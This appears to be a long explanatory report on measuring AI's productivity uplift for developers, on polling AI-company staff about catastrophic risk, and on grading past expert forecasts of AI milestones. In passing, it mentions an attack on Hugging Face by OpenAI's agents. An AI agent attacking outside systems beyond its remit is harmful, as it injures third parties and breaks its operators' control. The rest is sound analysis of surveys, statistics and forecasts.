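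Respondents' median estimate of their value uplift was 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in the first trial believed they had at about that time, although their recorded times showed a slowdown. People's memories may match their earlier impressions even when both are wrong, though the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work.

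In METR's survey, respondents reported higher value uplift if they used AI more, had used it for longer, worked at start-ups, or used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew that developers in the trial had misjudged their speed, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. It could instead have made them too cautious, or their work may suit AI less.

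Most of the highest estimates seem overstated. METR examined seven people who had put their value uplift at 10× or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their uplift. Two others described agents doing work that METR doubted agents could do. Another seemed to have agents producing an impressive quantity of work, though probably not ten times the value. METR couldn't judge the other two.

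Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Enthusiasts may therefore be over-represented in the survey, whereas they were the most likely to decline to take part in the second experiment. The survey and the experiment are probably biased in opposite directions, so the true figure probably lies between their results.

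### What people report and what computers record

Logs of work don't depend on anyone's memory. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared logs of 800 developers' activity in programming editors made by JetBrains, from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 other developers who used AI tools.

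In the survey, 82.3% said AI had increased their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions grew by 102 a month, compared with 7.6 for non-users. AI users therefore added about 17 deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, while non-users added about 10. Half of those surveyed thought they edited their code as often as before.

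Amount of typing is a questionable measure of the benefit of tools meant to reduce typing, and these tools are early ones. The survey respondents also weren't the people whose activity was logged, so the study can't show that any individual was mistaken. It suggests that people notice the extra code more readily than the extra rework.

A later study of coding agents, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026), followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in the summer of 2026. It compared each engineer's token use, the amount of text that passes between the engineer's agents and the AI models, with the number of commits, or saved changes to the code. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits.

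JetBrains also surveyed 412 employees anonymously. Among technical staff who assessed a coding agent, the median reported saving was 10 hours in the past week. For someone who works 40 hours, that week's work would otherwise have taken 50, an uplift of 1.25×. A speed uplift of 3×, the median in METR's survey, would mean saving 80 hours a week. The samples differ, but asking for hours may produce more careful answers, because someone who writes "3×" may not realize they are claiming that the week's work would otherwise have taken two more weeks.

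The estimate of 10 hours saved could still be right, because the token data compare heavier use of agents with lighter use, rather than with no use. In 89% of the assessments, respondents had also used the agent for something other than coding, such as research or planning, which may never lead to a commit. But 59% said that the week's tasks had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". The estimate also leaves out the time that other people lose. Of the employees who answered a question about this, 55% had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week.

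### More code, and what becomes of it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes). The researchers analysed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company.

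A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience. The company came close to its target in April 2026, ten months after the order. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

This is good evidence that AI can raise output a great deal, and it fits what engineers say better than the 2025 trial does. It is also compatible with the trial, which used mature projects, because the gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old code. But He and colleagues regard the company as a best case. It paid for unlimited AI use, and its engineers knew which metric their managers were tracking.

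Someone also has to check the extra code, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company didn't have to undo or repair changes more often, so quality may not have suffered there, but it apparently has elsewhere. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose review times and bugs grew several times faster than their output.

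Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the extra work through to finished software in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

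| Measure | Output after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The same developers can look 17 times as productive or 1.3 times as productive, depending on the measure. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do to review changes and prepare releases. In four app marketplaces, they also found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

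Counting releases is also flawed, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts as one. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which includes most of what an AI laboratory's engineers write. Even so, an engineer who judges her productivity by the amount of code produced is using the measure that AI inflates the most.

### From faster tasks to faster AI progress

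AI companies want to know how much uplift speeds up the development of AI, and that is a smaller number than the uplift itself. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose half of a researcher's work is coding and AI makes the coding four times faster. A project that took 100 days, 50 of them on coding, now takes 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 days, which is 1.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still need 50 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2×. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has run into a textbook example, with human code review now delaying the rest of the work.

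The 80% in that headline also implies a smaller speedup than it might seem to. If coding were half of the job and Claude did 80% of the coding without taking any human time, the job would take 40% less time, making it 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7 times faster.

Computing power is another limit. Researchers who think of experiments twice as fast can't run twice as many unless the company also buys more chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from an AI safety research organisation, suggests this rough formula for the pace of research:

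research progress = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, staff who work 1.6 times faster make research about 1.3 times faster. The post also assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, which don't depend on how fast researchers work. AI that makes coding four times faster would therefore make overall progress 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 = 1.2 times as fast.

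The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research also considers 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for staff, and either value would change the results below a good deal.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview says staff reported about a fourfold uplift from AI. *When AI builds itself*, also from Anthropic, describes this figure as the median estimate of how much more output they produced than they would have without any AI. It came from a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, whereas Anthropic asked only 18 people about replacing a junior colleague.

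A Redwood Research post objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4×" meant. Read literally, it would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings, writing and thinking, in one hour. The post calls this serial labour acceleration, and its author guesses that the true figure was about 1.55×. If he had believed 4×, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until AI fully automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

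The post lists other meanings of "uplift" that describe much less valuable gains. A company could do its current work four times faster because staff had filled their days with tasks that AI does quickly, like the researcher with her dashboard. Or AI could be as useful as hiring four times as many people, who would get in each other's way. METR's respondents gave higher figures for speed than for value, so Anthropic's staff may have been honestly reporting their speed.

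A reader who replied to Redwood Research thought that even serial acceleration was an imperfect measure, because it compares two companies doing different things. Staff who worked four times as fast without AI would still produce less code than staff with AI, because writing it by hand would take much longer than having AI write it. They would do more of other kinds of work instead. Anthropic has since published more details of the poll.

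Kwa (2026), writing for METR but giving an opinion that some colleagues there reject, argues for a higher figure than Redwood Research's. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding once took half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model in which extra code brings diminishing returns, uplift is then

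8^0.5 ≈ 2.8×.

This is higher than the 2× limit from Amdahl's law because the model lets researchers get more out of a project by writing more code for it, such as code for extra checks. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise rules out a fixed mix of coding and other work. If every project needed a set amount of code, and other work went no faster, Anthropic's total code could have at most doubled.

The argument works only if the new code is about as useful as the old. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and correcting for that brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2×. Some of the remaining code may also be of little use, such as tools people build because building them has become easy and fun. Kwa allows for these problems and settles on about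 2.5×.

Redwood Research's formula shows how much the disagreement matters for the pace of AI progress:

| Speed-up of staff | Research progress, with the same computing power | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.5× (Kwa's estimate) | 1.66× | 1.44× |
| 4× (the poll, read literally) | 2.15× | 1.75× |
| 5.3× | 2.5× | 2× |

None of the first three rows shows a doubling of overall progress, which Anthropic treats as a dramatic acceleration. In April 2026 the company concluded that it was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the pace of progress, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Kwa thinks this is consistent with an uplift above 2×, because the uplift describes researchers, while the pace of progress describes the whole company, including its computing power. But Anthropic hasn't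 published how it measured the pace, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

Anthropic also estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If that meant 40×, the estimate is hard to believe, because Redwood Research expects a doubling at around 5× and says a model from another group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, would put it at about 8×. Anthropic's estimate makes more sense if staff answers mostly reflected enthusiasm and a reported 4× corresponded to a much smaller real acceleration. But then the same poll would be weak evidence of how fast its researchers were working.

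In November 2026, METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Under Redwood Research's formula, AI alone could explain this only if staff were working more than five times as fast. Models had improved since the spring, so the speedup may have grown that large. Alternatively, the formula may give too little weight to staff, or METR's rough estimate may be too high.

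## What is known about opinion on risk inside AI companies

Anthropic has asked its staff how much faster AI makes them work. But nobody seems to have published a representative poll of what employees at the leading AI companies think about catastrophic risk or how fast AI should develop. Employees can poll one another on anonymous workplace apps such as Blind, but even a large poll there wouldn't be representative, because only users who notice the question can vote.

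The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers doesn't measure opinion inside AI companies specifically, because respondents qualified through their publications, regardless of employer. Sandle takes the poll as a sign that unease has spread beyond safety campaigners.

The closest thing to an independent staff poll is an anonymous online survey by AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees. AIWI wrote the questions with Coventry University and opened the survey to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The listed topics are what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and how companies deal with them, but not the odds of a catastrophe or the right pace of development. AIWI has promised a report, but none seems to have appeared.

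Most claims about opinion inside the companies therefore rest on an open letter, a series of filmed interviews and a few personal statements.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers warn that AI may start to improve faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

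The signers don't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". But some clearly want more than preparation. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi supporting the letter, quotes three signers from OpenAI. Leo Gao wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", another opposed stopping, and Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

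The same post praises the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Such wording helps to collect signatures but makes the letter a poor measure of opinion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspects that even the phrase "emerging risks" may make outsiders think of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, while signers may be thinking of machines that replace humanity.

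The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter, and roughly 1,400 by September, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The first-day count therefore left out more than 200 people who were already willing to sign or soon became willing.

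Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided the number of signers at each of three companies by the company's employee count on LinkedIn that day. The lower rows of the table show what share of employees would have agreed with the letter if only some of those who agreed had signed it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 546 | 350 | 199 |
| Employees on LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |
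| Share who signed | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Share who agree, if half of them signed | 20% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Share who agree, if one in five signed | 49% | 17% | 9.7% |
| Share who agree, if one in ten signed | 98% | 33% | 19% |

Even the signing rates are rough. LinkedIn headcounts depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and at least one signer listed under Google works for its cloud business, so the rate for Google DeepMind may be too high. The signers also include recruiters and sales staff, so the rates are shares of all employees, not of researchers alone. thezvi adds that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed.

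Exact rates still wouldn't reveal how many employees agree. If *a* is the share who agree and *s* is the share of those people who sign, the signing rate is

*a* × *s*,

assuming nobody signs a letter they disagree with. Nobody knows *s*. Some employees never saw the letter, some dislike petitions, and some may have wanted a stronger text. thezvi notes that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list, but its staff may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, or simply not heard of the letter in time.

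The value of *s* may also differ between companies, because signing carries different risks and benefits at each. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) withheld their names, so many evidently saw some risk in signing openly. But Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An employee who signs a text that the employer helped to write may be taking no risk. Anthropic's signing rate was three times OpenAI's, but that doesn't show that its staff are three times as likely to agree.

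The letter is better evidence of the minimum number of employees who thought the world should prepare to control the pace of AI. More than a thousand signed it, including some of the most senior researchers in the industry, so the view can no longer be dismissed as that of a few dissidents.

### Palisade's interviews

By late September 2026, Palisade Research had published 12 of the 22 conversations it had recorded on the website frominside.ai. According to SMARTmania, Palisade warns that it relied on its own contacts, that safety staff are overrepresented, and that those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say.

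Palisade also isn't neutral. It says in its FAQ that it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month. Opinion could therefore have influenced whom Palisade knew, who agreed to appear on camera and which interviews it released first. Viewers can't check whether the ten unpublished interviews are much like the others.

The series also misses much of the industry. Only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left, while Anthropic staff made up nearly half of the letter's first signers.

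The interviews are more useful for understanding why people who see a large risk keep working on AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic employee, left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both are worried about AI, so whether someone stays at a company doesn't reliably indicate how much risk they see.

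### Four personal statements

Nanda and another interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, also gave probabilities. In the same month, Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger made the statements that drew the most public attention to the subject.

| Person | Position | Estimate | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | A "strong chance that we could all die", with no number | "The immediate future", if progress doesn't slow |
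| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher at Google DeepMind | At least 10% for human extinction | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% for human extinction | None reported |

Coxon's words come from a BBC interview quoted in Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, and Hubinger's come from a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. SMARTmania reports Nanda's and Irving's estimates. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Nanda called his own estimate ridiculously high.

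The missing time spans make these estimates hard to compare. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and some danger after that, should give more than 10% when there is no time limit. Hubinger's estimate may therefore be more pessimistic than Nanda's, even though both are about 10%.

Fortune (2026) similarly describes the 10% median from the 2022 ESPAI as close to Hubinger's figure. But the ESPAI question had no time limit and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction alone within a decade, so he is considerably more worried than the typical researcher in that survey.

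In his resignation posts, Coxon said AI's developers believe that it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he later told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027. Losing control is different from extinction, though it may lead to it. He and Hubinger both said that current models pose no threat of extinction, so their fears are about systems that don't exist yet.

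Coxon's statement about what developers believe is secondhand evidence of his colleagues' views. He had worked at two of the leading companies and presumably heard many conversations on the subject, but he didn't count how many people held each view. The "could" in his statement might also mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

Critics questioned Coxon's expertise. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, compared consulting him about extinction to "asking your AC guy about climate change". A lack of expertise may be a reason not to rely on Coxon's forecast, but it has no bearing on whether he described his colleagues' opinions accurately.

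These four statements are also not independent of the letter and the interviews, since Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda all signed the letter and two of the estimates come from Palisade's series. The statements are very weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. Even if only one in twenty of Anthropic's roughly 5,600 employees put the risk above 10%, about 280 people could truthfully post what Hubinger posted.

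News coverage favours high estimates, because an employee who puts the risk at 1% makes a less interesting story. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects warnings from nine experts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", which readers could easily take for the normal range of opinion. Such lists can also mix different outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

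### Reasons to speak and to stay silent

Employees have good reasons to play down the danger in public. Many own shares in their company, which could lose value if governments slowed AI down, and few people enjoy criticising colleagues they like. Contracts have also limited what employees can say. The Hill reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies.

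Some employees may fear for their jobs. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest. Such firings can make colleagues more careful about what they say, even if the firings had nothing to do with speaking out.

LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* quotes Coxon as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how worried they are.

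Reporters can get around this by promising anonymity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Axios spoke to more than two dozen sources in November 2026 and found several employees who feared that executives would put profit before safety. Anonymous sources aren't necessarily typical of employees, however. Even if all of these sources worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would be about one in 600 of the two companies' staff.

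Self-selection probably works in the other direction, because worried employees have more reason to sign letters, give interviews and resign in public. Self-selection also affects who works at these companies. Some people join safety teams because they fear the technology, while others leave for the same reason, so a poll of current staff would miss those too worried to stay.

Many outsiders suspect that the alarm is marketing. In *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, Ghaffary describes the usual arguments that dire predictions advertise the products' power, make the companies look like responsible owners, and encourage regulation that suits them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers of Palisade's series to distrust her because the company pays her.

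This suspicion is more plausible for company endorsements than for Coxon, who gave up his job and accused both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives". It also doesn't easily explain why 267 people signed the letter anonymously, since an anonymous signature is unlikely to please an employer. But it remains possible for signers who openly backed a text that their managers supported.

These biases don't necessarily cancel out. Self-selection affects who speaks, while fear of the employer affects both who speaks and what they say. Worried people are probably over-represented among those who speak publicly, but some of them may still understate their concern.

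### What an independent staff poll would need

A useful poll would start with a full list of staff. Only the companies have one, so they would have to share it or send the invitations themselves. The organiser could then calculate a response rate and report separate results for researchers, safety teams and sales staff. AIWI's survey has no such list, and respondents don't have to name their employer.

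A high response rate would also limit the error from non-response. If 80% of staff answered and half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction, the share of all staff with that view would be between 40% and 60%, whatever the other 20% thought. With a response rate of about 10%, as in the latest ESPAI, the same split among respondents would leave a range of about 5% to 95%.

Staff would also have to trust that their employer could never see their answers. This conflicts with the need to verify that only employees take part. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its page, but also says there that the organisers monitor metadata to detect fake respondents. An outside organisation could address both needs by giving each person on the staff list a single-use code and keeping no record of who received which. It could also refuse to publish results for very small groups, since an average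 for a team of three reveals too much about each member's answers.

Randomised response would protect people even if the answers leaked. Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction within 30 years is at least 10%. Each respondent privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Half of the answers are then truthful and a quarter are automatic yeses, so if *t* is the true share of yeses, the observed share is

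*y* = *t*/2 + 1/4, which gives *t* = 2*y* − 1/2.

If 40% answer "yes", the true share is about 30%. A manager who saw one person's "yes" couldn't tell whether it reflected an opinion or a coin flip. But in this example, the poll needs more than four times as many respondents to be as precise as one that asks the question directly.

The wording should stay the same at every company and in every round. Copying ESPAI's questions would allow a comparison with published authors, but a staff poll could improve on those questions by asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, with a time limit for each. Respondents should be able to enter any percentage, because an answer of "below 50%", as in Anthropic's poll on replacing junior researchers, reveals little. The poll should also ask separately whether respondents want all companies to slow down together and whether they want their own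 company to slow down alone. Someone who wants the first may not want the second, and the letter's signers stress the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

Companies may be reluctant to take part in a poll. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that they fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. A poll that found widespread alarm could have that effect, so the companies would need to agree beforehand that the organiser could publish the results, whatever they were.

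The organiser should also repeat the poll on dates fixed well in advance, so that nobody can time it to follow a scandal or a successful product launch. Even then, staff turnover could distort the trend. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees want slower progress and 100 of them resign. If 30 of their 100 replacements want slower progress, the share falls from 30% to 23%, although nobody has changed their mind. Also polling former employees would show whether the company had become less worried or had only lost its most worried staff.

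## How earlier survey forecasts turned out

Better polls would show more precisely what researchers believe, but not whether they are right. Nobody can yet check the forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, though the same surveys included forecasts of smaller achievements, and some of those dates have passed.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored if it gives a probability, a date and an event that people can check. "AI will soon be good at maths" has none of these. An example with all three is "There is a 30% chance that an AI system will score at least 80% on this test by 31 December". People who disagree about everything else in AI should still agree on whether a system reached that score in time.

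One common measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences over all *N* forecasts:

((*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²) / *N*

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 10% chance, and one of them happens. She scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on that event, far worse than the 0.25 scored by a colleague who gives every event a 50% chance. But she scores only 0.01 on each of the other nine, so her average is 0.09, while his is 0.25.

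| Events that happen, out of ten | Score for always saying 10% | Score for always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If she gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One of them happening is therefore no evidence that she is poorly calibrated, although five happening would be.

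That arithmetic assumes that the events are unrelated, which is rarely true in AI. A single new model can reach several milestones at once, so a list of 32 milestones provides far fewer than 32 independent tests.

### The 2016 forecasts, graded in 2023

In the first ESPAI, respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and winning at poker. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none chose to try.

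Levermore (2023) graded the answers of respondents who had named years. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. His table of forecasts and verdicts gives these totals:

| Chance the experts gave | Milestones | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

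The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both figures) when he made every predicted wait 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter, so the experts had the overall pace about right.

It is less clear that the experts knew which tasks AI would master first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score was 0.31 instead of 0.21, which he takes as slight evidence that they did. But shuffled forecasts are easy to beat, because they attach confident predictions to the wrong tasks. Someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance, the share that actually happened, would also have scored 0.21, without any skill at telling easy tasks from hard ones. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, though, and Levermore rounded probabilities down, which obscures some of what the experts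 knew.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Alexander graded the same list and was even more impressed. By his count, the experts expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by about 2022, and it hadn't.

### Why the next round did so much worse

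In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than these respondents expected and none came on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did.

AI had already reached some of the milestones when the 2022 survey asked about them. An AI called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, and all three of Alexander's judges counted that as reaching the poker milestone. The 2022 respondents expected it in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved and looked for a harder reading of the question. That can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that, according to the judges, AI first reached with ChatGPT, a few months after the survey closed. Respondents had predicted those would take four to ten years.

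Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. If a task sounds about seven years away, people surveyed in 2016 will say 2023 and people surveyed in 2022 will say 2029. If AI then does it in 2023, the 2016 forecast will look accurate and the 2022 forecast six years too late, even though both groups reasoned the same way.

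The data partly fit this theory. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same number of years until each milestone, and not at all if they had held firm views and learned nothing new. The 2016 dates also look suspiciously round, since 15 of the 32 in Alexander's table fall exactly ten years after the survey. On this view, the success of the 2016 forecasts was at least partly luck.

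Both sets of verdicts are debatable. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI couldn't yet write a high-scoring school essay, while Alexander counted that milestone as reached in 2023. Alexander also marks speech transcription and making video from a new angle as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 survey. If both had been achieved, the 2022 survey's respondents did even worse than he says.

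### Seven milestones in late 2026

Respondents as a group gave each event below an even chance of happening by the date shown. Grace and colleagues published the first four dates after the 2016 round and the last three after the 2023 round. The last two columns are judgements.

| Task | Survey | Even chance by | State in late 2026 | Does the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Very probably met | Partly; it sets no test |
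| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met | Yes; AI was early |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due | Only with data on cost and quality |
| Produce publishable mathematics routinely | 2016 | about 2060 | Much closer than expected | Only if mathematicians judge the work |
| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | 2028 | Probably met | Mostly; someone must check its security |
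| Imitate a particular artist's new song | 2023 | about 2028 | Uncertain | Only with a blind listening test |
| Fine-tune a language model | 2023 | 2028 | Almost certainly met | Yes |

The standard for translation is low. AI has to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for "most types of text" and most popular languages. Neither Levermore nor Alexander thought AI had managed this by early 2023, but language models have improved a lot since. There is no agreed test, so nobody can say whether they met the standard in 2023, 2024 or later, and therefore whether the forecast was early or late.

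How accurate the essay forecast was depends on which version one uses. Alexander calls the experts exactly right because the median answer among those who named a year was 2023. The published forecast, which also includes people who gave probabilities for fixed years, was 2026, about three years too late. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors, which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text, not AI authorship.

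Under the survey's standard, truck driving is automated only when machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than a person, so a few driverless lorries on motorways would not be enough. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016. The original forecast gave a 50% chance of a date later than 2027, so it would not be clearly wrong if 2027 passed without success.

In mathematics, by contrast, AI progressed faster than the 2016 respondents expected. They predicted that AI would match the best students in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard American contest, around 2050. By 2023, respondents expected this within ten years. Grace and colleagues mention an index published in April 2024 that listed competition mathematics among AI's weak points. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.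 According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark saturated in September 2026, meaning that the problems had become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

To meet the research milestone, AI must choose theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously", at a standard that top journals would publish. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about when that has happened, but a forecast of 2060 now looks much too late.

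Fine-tuning is the easiest of the 2023 tasks to judge. Given a one-sentence request, AI must download an open language model and fine-tune it until its score on a chosen test improves by any amount. The seven problems in RE-Bench include fine-tuning GPT-2, an older model. By the end of 2025, the best AI's average score on five of the seven was above the human baseline. The problems come with more help than a one-sentence request, but the results are still strong evidence that AI can do the task.

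The website milestone covers the visible pages, the software behind them and a secure connection for payments. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so at least one leading laboratory could very likely do this within a year. But a site can appear to work and still leak card numbers, so a fair test would need a security expert.

The song milestone requires that experienced listeners can't tell the imitation from a new song by, for example, Taylor Swift. The wording doesn't define how many listeners are needed or how many mistakes they may make. One convincing imitation wouldn't show that AI had met the milestone, because a producer could have thrown away a hundred bad ones.

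Other forecasts came true late or had not come true when the graders checked. In Alexander's table, AI learned to sort very long lists and to answer simple factual questions about a year later than expected. The 2016 respondents expected AI to win at Angry Birds in about three years and to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant in under six. It could do neither in 2023. These forecasts are hard to prove wrong, though, because a task counts as "feasible" if a laboratory could have solved it, even if none tried.

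Alexander counted nine of the 15 milestones expected in 2026 as still open in 2023, so grading the whole list again now would be much more informative than either earlier grading.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's panellists make more precise forecasts over shorter periods. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

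The website that runs the benchmark changes its problems over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. Later models may score lower on a harder set. But the institute says the 2026 result can't fall below 33%, because the question is about the best score.

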